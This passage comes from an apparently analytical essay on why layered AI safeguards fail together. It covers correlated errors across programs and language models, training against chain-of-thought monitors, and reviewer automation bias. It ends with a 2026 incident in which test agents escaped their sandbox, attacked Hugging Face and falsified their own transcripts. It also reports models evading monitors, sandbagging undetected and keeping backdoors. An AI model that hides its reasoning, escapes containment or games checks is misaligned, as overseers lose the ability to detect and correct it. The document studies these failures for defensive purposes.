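Dung and Mai released *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. In both versions, the table contradicts the text about two techniques that matter to the conclusions.

The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification. But according to the text, AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both, and Dung and Mai later treat early deception as a possible problem for every technique except debate and Scientist AI. One reason they give for pursuing iterated amplification is that it is among the techniques with the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, it has four instead of two and no longer belongs in that group.

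Dung and Mai's table and detailed analysis both list bad generalisation as a failure mode of representation engineering, since the method might teach a model to deceive more skilfully. But in the discussion they write that the technique is prone to deception and not to debate's other failure modes, which include bad generalisation. The table is probably right, because the detailed argument supports it and Dung and Mai claim only that the two techniques together prevent "almost all" failure modes. The discussion also gives representation engineering a moderate safety tax, while the table gives it none.

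A smaller mismatch concerns Scientist AI, for which the text lists capability as a failure mode but the table leaves the question open. These mismatches don't ruin the analysis, which Dung and Mai offer as a demonstration of a method. But changing one entry can alter which research looks most promising, and they have no data to settle which entry is correct.

### What a shared failure mode leaves open

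Two techniques with the same failure mode need not fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models become deceptive early in training, and that each of two techniques fails half the time if this happens and never otherwise. Each technique then has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is also 5% if they always fail together, 2.5% if their failures are independent once the models are deceptive, and zero if each always works when the other fails. The table would have the same two entries in all three cases.

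A shared failure mode is still a good reason to expect correlated failures. Even the 2.5% is ten times the 0.25% a developer would get by multiplying 5% by 5%. But the table doesn't give the size of the correlation or the probability of any of the seven conditions, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a stack of safeguards would fail.

The table also leaves out most of the layers that companies now use. Dung and Mai considered only methods that make the model itself safer and set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and outside controls. Of the four safeguards in the chatbot example, only the refusal training would appear in the table. Dung and Mai think the omitted measures are promising additions because these measures differ so much from the seven techniques. That is plausible for the human reviewer, but an output filter made from a language model may be less different than it seems.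 Developers can test that directly.

### Programs written from one specification

The best-known test of this kind used ordinary software. Advocates of N-version programming expected separately written programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested only that expectation.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data, decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and produced 241 results for each input. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each student, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. They then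 ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a software researcher's blog. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson needed a test statistic above 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence, and they got 100.51.

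Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of zero or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared at both universities.

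Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another possibility was that testing catches one-off mistakes but leaves shared ones, which is close to Popov and Littlewood's later warning.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work, which had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Knight and Leveson had cautioned from the start that the result, which came from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, might not extend to other software. For AI safeguards, the experiment shows that keeping two teams apart doesn't guarantee that their products will fail independently. But a company can't use the size of the effect in radar software to estimate how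 often its own two filters will miss the same request. The experiment also used random inputs, not inputs chosen to make the programs fail.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models, which ran in five coding systems and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

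Using different programming languages didn't help much. Shape of Code analysed each language separately and counted 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. If both analyses used the same records, at least 416 of the 429 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in each language.

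Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had taken great care over the same specification, had doubted that it explained their own students' common faults. The disagreement matters for AI safeguards because they also have a specification, the policy that defines which requests are harmful. If the chatbot company's policy doesn't specify whether a working recipe in a novel counts as harmful, two filters from different suppliers could both learn to let it through. Clarifying the policy might then help more than buying a third filter.

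Using several programs still helped, even though they did not fail independently. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Even a large experiment can't show that a stack is safe enough to prevent a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. AI safeguards have the same problem. If the chatbot company sends 10,000 harmful requests through its stack and none gets past every layer, it can be 95% confident only that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. It also has to assume that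 real requests will resemble its test requests.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safeguards are language models or classifiers made from them, so a company might buy from different developers in the hope that the safeguards will have different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how different such models are. They collected the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and that 349 models gave to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

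On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but buying from different companies would not have helped much. On Helm, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A company that chose the most accurate model from each of several developers would therefore tend to pick models that make the same mistakes.

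These percentages can't go directly into the formula for joint failure, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They also mean little for filters that can only block or allow, because two filters that both miss a harmful request always give the same wrong answer. The study is better evidence that language models share causes of error than of how often a stack of them would fail.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that is closer to a stack of safeguards. They had 20 language models score applicants' résumés against job descriptions and let each simulated firm interview its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the 20 firms had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected were presumably poor candidates whom any competent firm would turn down, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as errors. The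 same design would measure how often all the filters miss the same request if it used harmful requests instead of applicants, with a known right answer for each.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so plain agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The measure, called CAPA, removes this effect:

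similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option. When the only choices are to block or allow, the formula needs only whether each decision was right, so a company could apply it to filters. In the chatbot with shared hard requests, any two layers are both right or both wrong on 88.7% of harmful requests, which gives a similarity of 0.37. When two layers have the same failure rate, their similarity score equals the correlation between their failures.

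Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. They had nine judges grade answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One large judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. An output filter that works as an AI judge could likewise be most lenient towards a model that resembles it.

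They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. However, the study found a correlation but not its cause, and it used multiple-choice questions that no attacker had chosen. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

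Goel and colleagues mention a case in which two safeguards, unlearning and refusal training, were less different than their designers intended. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that the two methods worked in similar ways. A company that used both might count them as two slices when they gave little more protection than one.

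### Votes by panels of models

Researchers have since measured how much is gained by putting several models together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a test of nine AI judges from seven model families on questions where people's answers were available for comparison. The result is a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the formula for k judges:

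effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

The nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, which implies an average correlation between judges of roughly 0.33 to 0.44. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

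Fifteen safeguards can still be better than one if any of them can block a request, because the stack then doesn't depend on a majority. All fifteen models missed the same 1.6% of the Colombian questions, while the best model alone missed 9.5%. In an exam, nobody can tell which model to believe, but a stack of safeguards can act on any single alarm.

The 1.6% is still much higher than it would be if the models' errors were independent. In that case, even if each of the fifteen models had been right only half the time, all of them would have been wrong on only about 0.003% of the questions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point, that a blind spot shared by a family of models limits how reliable a chain of checks by that family can become.

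An average correlation can also hide the value of a check that matters in only a few cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* argues that measures such as effective votes miss this, and cites a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) as an earlier use of the idea. When five models split three to two on a question, the system runs a formal logic checker. The checker affects few questions, but it can change the answer to those, and it doesn't reason the way a language model does. Similarly, the chatbot's human reviewer sees only the answers that the company holds back, so a correlation measured over all requests would be little help in judging whether the reviewer is worth the expense.

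### Testing the whole stack

None of these experiments sent harmful requests through a complete set of safeguards. Yang's test of two AI judges comes closer, but it covered only two layers and involved no attacker.

As evidence about layers of training, Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Three standard methods could fail to remove the backdoor even when used together: human feedback, further training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training. This supports the view that several kinds of training may amount to one slice. The experiment doesn't show how often these methods would fail together on problems that arise by accident, or whether a separate output filter would have caught the misbehaviour.

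Researchers have also found that an attacker can defeat a layered pipeline one layer at a time, so a pipeline that does well on ordinary test requests may still fail under attack.

The chatbot company could adapt Knight and Leveson's design to find out how its layers fail together. It would send every test request to every layer, including requests that an earlier layer had blocked, and record which layers failed on each. It could then compare the whole stack's failure rate with each layer's on the same requests. Its everyday records can't provide this comparison, because requests that the input filter blocks never reach the output filter.

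The test is harder with a language model than it was with radar software, because when the model refuses a request, the output filter has no harmful answer to check. Testers could get one from a copy of the model without refusal training, but that copy might write a plainer answer than the original would after a successful attack, which would make the filter look better than it is. So the company would also have to run the stack in its normal order and let people attack it.

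In place of the trusted 28th program, the company would also need a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful. Human experts are slow and expensive, so the company might use another language model. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. If the judge misses the same harmful answers as the safeguards, the company will record no failure when one gets through every layer.

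## How one safeguard changes another

If the chatbot company sends every test request to each layer separately, it learns which requests two layers both miss, but not whether one layer works differently when the other is present. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of harmful answers when working alone, but 50% of those that get past an output filter. The filter may have removed the easy cases, leaving the reviewer with harder ones. Or the reviewer may be reading less carefully because the filter has already checked everything, in which case the two safeguards interact, meaning that one changes how the other behaves.

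The company could find out by giving the reviewer the same answers without mentioning the filter. If the reviewer still misses half of them, the answers are hard, and a safeguard with different weaknesses would help. If the reviewer misses only 20%, knowing about the filter is what makes the reviewer miss more, and another filter could worsen the problem. A Swiss cheese drawing can't show this difference. Reason described holes that open, close and move, but the drawing doesn't show that adding one slice can enlarge the holes in another.

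### Training a model against its monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat or cause harm. This works only while the reasoning reveals such plans, and the way the developer trains the model can change whether it does.

When the developer uses the monitor's flags as penalties during reinforcement learning, the model can avoid a penalty by dropping the flagged plan or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. Training reinforces both, since the penalty depends only on what the monitor recognises. Flags become rarer either way, so a developer who counts them can't tell whether the model behaves better or only writes more carefully.

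The same thing can happen with an output filter. Suppose the chatbot's model writes 1,000 harmful answers a month and the filter blocks 900 of them. The company starts to penalise the model for each blocked answer. The model stops writing 800 of the 900, but it learns to write the other 100 with nicknames that the filter doesn't recognise. The filter now blocks none of the remaining harmful answers, so the number that reach users doubles from 100 to 200. The result would be better if the training also taught the model to refuse the requests that the filter had always missed. The company couldn't tell which outcome it had from the filter's records, which would show no blocked answers in either case.

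Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach them to mislead, and that a monitor can become unreliable once its scores help shape the model it watches. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

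OpenAI tries to keep written reasoning away from its automated graders, and The Indian Express reported that its September 2026 guidelines include this rule. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. These accidents provide some evidence about how much exposure does harm. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline under enough pressure. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

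These accidents suggest that a monitor can still be useful after a grader has had limited exposure to the model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the effect of deliberate penalties, because a grader that happens to see the reasoning may seldom penalize the model for it.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The title of OpenAI's March 2026 post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, was also reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning has trouble hiding anything in it. But six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, said that Astra was harder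 to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from OpenAI's tests on more than 13,000 tasks. Researchers told each model to change its reasoning in a particular way and checked whether it did. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

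A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), looked for the causes by measuring how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

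If that is right, hiding the reasoning from graders removes only one source of the problem. Developers use better text prediction and reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and this work can weaken the monitor even if they never train against it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, offers some confirmation from outside the company. The institute's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

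The evidence on Astra has limits. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

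That comparison is harder to interpret if the monitors' effectiveness has changed. Suppose two models each misbehave on 100 tasks. If monitors catch 80 of the older model's cases but only 40 of the newer one's, the number of flags falls by half even though behaviour hasn't improved. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favoured Astra, so weaker detection probably isn't the whole explanation. But a developer can't use the number of flags to measure alignment without knowing how well the monitor works on each model.

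OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But that set of tasks is not fixed. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only instructions to software tools, even at the highest reasoning settings. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki helped to write the 2025 warning, as did researchers at Redwood Research.

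### Checking after a machine has checked

People can also become less careful when they work behind an automated safeguard. Suppose the chatbot company's output filter misses 10% of harmful answers, and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful answers, the filter would pass 100, and the company would expect the reviewer to miss 20 of those. If the reviewer relaxes and misses half instead, 50 get through, two and a half times as many as the company expected. The filter is still worth having, because the reviewer alone would have missed 200.

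The reviewer has a good reason to relax, and this layer can weaken without the reviewer or the managers being careless. Suppose one answer in a hundred was harmful before the company installed the filter. The filter removes nine out of ten of these, leaving about one harmful answer in a thousand. The reviewer can now read carefully all day and find nothing, and the managers have an argument for shortening the forty seconds allowed for each case.

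Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues describe it in aviation and in the monitoring of automated tasks, where people overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. For a reviewer who checks answers after a filter, overlooking problems is the greater danger, because any harmful answer that reaches the reviewer is one the filter failed to flag. The reviewer may take the lack of a flag as evidence that the answer is safe.

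In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Suppose the chatbot's reviewer can release an answer with one click but has to write a paragraph to block it. The experiment suggests that this interface would raise the miss rate even if the reviewer's skill stayed the same. Hiring reviewers who like the technology could raise it too.

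Skills can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors at several colonoscopy centres, whose ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began to use AI support. Turning off a filter may be enough to make a relaxed reviewer attentive again, but it won't immediately restore lost skills. The company would discover the loss when the filter had failed and only the reviewer was left. However, the colonoscopy study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the decline.

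Two other findings are less directly relevant to a reviewer's work. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This is a correlation based on self-reports, and it could mean that people who dislike checking things use AI more. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. A reviewer who reads a model's assessment before forming their own could be influenced in the same way, but reviewing an answer is a different task from writing an essay.

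None of these studies measured how far a reviewer's miss rate rises when a filter works first, which is what the company most needs to know. The increase from 20% to 50% is an invented example. Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so a figure from a hospital wouldn't transfer to a chatbot. The company would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rates with and without the filter.

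### Decay that other layers conceal

Layers can also weaken without anyone noticing because the remaining layers keep preventing accidents. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this the fallacy of defence in depth. Neglecting a system's only protection soon has visible results, but neglecting one of several usually doesn't. People under pressure to save time or money therefore come to believe that neglecting a layer is harmless. People maintaining the other layers can draw the same conclusion from the lack of accidents, and then nobody knows how many protections still work.

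Suppose the chatbot receives 100 harmful requests a month, and its input filter, refusal training and output filter each miss 10% of them independently. On average, one harmful answer gets out every ten months. Then an update raises the input filter's miss rate to 50%. If this filter were the only safeguard, harmful answers would rise from 10 a month to 50, and the company would probably notice within days. With the other two layers in place, the rate rises to one every two months, and there is a 61% chance of no incident in the first month after the update. If the output filter's miss rate later rises to 50% too, 2.5 harmful answers get out each month, 25 times the original rate.

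The company could have detected the first fault without waiting for an accident if it had counted refusals. The refusal training stopped about 9 harmful requests a month when the input filter worked properly, and about 45 after the update. By stopping the extra requests, it hid the fault from the company's count of incidents. Rasmussen's problem is therefore partly one of record-keeping. A company learns very little about its layers from accidents alone, but it can see one weakening if it records where each hazard stopped.

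This method doesn't work when the decay produces no alarms. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a possible case. Anthropic disclosed that, while training Claude Mythos, it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of reasoning during Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing that earlier error, so that it couldn't happen again.

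The rule that keeps a model's reasoning away from the reward function protects the monitor that reads that reasoning. When the rule failed, training and monitoring could both continue, so there was no obvious symptom. Redwood Research doesn't claim that other safeguards concealed the error, and a company with only one safeguard might have missed it too. The case supports only the narrower point that a protection can stay broken through several generations of a model before anyone finds out. Counting the monitor's alerts wouldn't have helped much, because a model that had learned to leave incriminating text out of its reasoning would have triggered fewer of them.

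### Protection that invites more risk

A safeguard can change how much danger reaches the stack, as well as how well the other layers work. Suppose the chatbot company multiplies the miss rates of its filter and reviewer and concludes that together they let through 2% of harmful answers. It decides the product is safe enough to offer to many more people, or to use for chemistry questions it used to refuse. Harmful answers rise from 1,000 a month to 5,000. The managers expect 100 of these to get out, half the 200 that the reviewer alone used to miss, so they see the expansion as cautious. But if the reviewer has become less careful and 5% get out, that is 250 a month, a quarter more than before the company had a filter.

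In any such case, the filter stops helping when the factor by which harmful answers increase, multiplied by the filter's miss rate and the reviewer's new miss rate, exceeds the 20% that the reviewer alone would have missed.

| Reviewer's miss rate behind the filter | Harmful answers that get out | Growth that cancels the filter's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 2% | 10 times |
| 35% | 3.5% | 5.7 times |
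| 50% | 5% | 4 times |
| 100% (no longer checks) | 10% | 2 times |

The company might still defend the expansion because each harmful answer is a quarter as likely to reach users as before, and far more people benefit from the product. Whether that justifies 50 more harmful answers a month depends on what they contain. The trade is reasonable if the extra answers are rude, but not if they are poison recipes. A company that reports only the percentage would show a fourfold improvement even though total harm grew.

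Safety researchers call this risk compensation. People accept more danger when they feel better protected, which can cancel some or all of the safeguard's benefit. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied accidents with nuclear weapons, made a similar argument about redundancy, the use of spare components or extra guards. An organisation that trusts its backups may run the system harder. People who know that someone else is on guard may do less themselves, like the reviewer who relies on the filter.

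Sagan also warned that an extra component can cause an accident that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The standard example is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In a Swiss cheese drawing, a new slice can be useless if its hole is large enough, but it can't create a hazard.

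*Hot cheese*, a medical paper, proposes a different model for this reason. It accepts that people like Reason's model because it is clear and memorable, but repeats the criticism that it portrays complex systems as static. In the hot cheese model the layers are active, so adding a defence can also add hazards. Dekker's account of the nurses whose DO NOT DISTURB vests attracted interruptions would fit this model. The chatbot company could create hazards in a similar way. If it stores answers awaiting review, it builds up a collection of working recipes that someone could steal. If its filter blocks ordinary medical questions, a worried parent may turn to a chatbot with no safeguards. A safety test can also do harm if it gives an AI model dangerous tools.

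The hot cheese model is a better reminder of these effects than Reason's drawing, but the company can't use either one to predict which layers will create hazards or how large those hazards will be. For each new safeguard, someone still has to ask what people will do differently once it is in place.

AI developers consider protections when deciding how much risk to take. OpenAI's account of its risk management says that, at each stage from training to deployment, it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Better protections therefore allow it to give a more capable model to more people. This is sensible, just as good brakes are a reason to let a train go faster. For example, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, strengthened the protections accordingly, and released it.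 Such a decision depends on an accurate estimate of how well the protections work together. If a company expands its use of a system based on an estimated failure rate of 2%, but the true rate is 5%, it takes more risk than it intended. If it had kept its use constant, it would still be safer than before. OpenAI's documents show that protections influence release decisions, but they don't show that OpenAI has overestimated those protections.

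### What design can do about it

Defenders of layering can reply that these are faults of particular designs, and that a developer who expects the effects can reduce them. Some evidence supports this reply, more strongly for some mechanisms than for others.

Automation bias has known countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later, and that making them think slowly and deliberately can counteract mental shortcuts such as accepting the first suggestion. They also recommend helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. The chatbot company could begin a new reviewer's training with cases that the filter got wrong. It could hide the filter's score until the reviewer had decided, and make blocking an answer as easy as releasing it. It could also add known harmful answers to the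 queue, so that the reviewer had something to find and the company could keep measuring the miss rate. These steps should help keep reviewers from relaxing, but the research doesn't show that they would bring a reviewer's miss rate all the way back from 50% to 20%.

Deliberate testing is the natural way to find decay in one safeguard when the other layers prevent the accidents that would expose it. OpenAI says that it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or communicate with agents that they should be isolated from, to learn whether its containment still holds against current models. It also measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, rather than assuming that the monitor's effectiveness stays constant. These practices are good in principle, but OpenAI adopted much of the current system after its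 agents attacked Hugging Face, and its account doesn't include the number of weaknesses the tests have found since.

For monitors, the easiest protection is to leave their scores out of training. A developer who wants to train on one monitor can keep another that never influences the model, and use it to check whether the misbehaviour has stopped or is only hidden. Developers can also make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI found in December 2025 that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable. A smaller model that does more reasoning can match a larger one that does less, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to reach the same result. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helps.

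It is unclear whether these measures can keep up. The December results came before Astra, and the later findings provide no evidence that a longer chain of thought helps if the model controls what goes into it. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Bengio and colleagues consider such monitors an efficient way to detect deception, but say that current versions are not robust or reliable. A developer who used the monitors' scores as rewards could also teach the model to evade them, so these monitors would need the same separation from training.

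Such a tax gives a developer a reason to accept a less monitorable model, especially if competitors don't incur it. To address this, the 2025 position paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. TNW points out that companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must also file a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards with the EU's AI Office. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the work. But if a model has stopped writing down the reasoning that matters, its inputs and outputs may look the same as those of a model whose reasoning would raise no concern.

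## The AI agent incidents of 2026 read in two ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had put several safeguards between its agents and the outside world, and the public record shows in some detail how those safeguards failed. The attack is therefore a good case for comparing the Swiss cheese model with a systemic accident model.

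Most of that record comes from two documents, both from August 26, 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on the causes and its response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

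### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and prove it worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could all use a shared service that supplied software packages.

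About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
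| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and blocks the known routes |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by another route and start a new message board |
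| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the attack |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. The attacking agents took administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, before OpenAI had discovered the attack, many of the agents stopped running, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

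The two documents differ on the motive the agents gave in their written reasoning. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out how to calculate correct flags within hours of starting the board, so they had the answers about two days before the attack. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags they had calculated.

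The second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that already had the answers and kept going. It also matters for prevention, because removing solutions from the internet would have done little to stop these agents. The attack was partly a response to a safeguard that existed only in the agents' reasoning, a check of their transcripts. A Swiss cheese diagram would show such a check as one more slice, but here the expectation of a check gave agents a reason to learn how to defeat it. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, though only in small trials.

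Many of the agents also had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898, or 22%. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Reading the attack as holes that lined up

An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would list the layers and look for the hole in each.

| Layer | What it should have done | Hole |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Keep the model within its task | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing |
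| Filters and review of actions | Block attacks | OpenAI ran the test without them |
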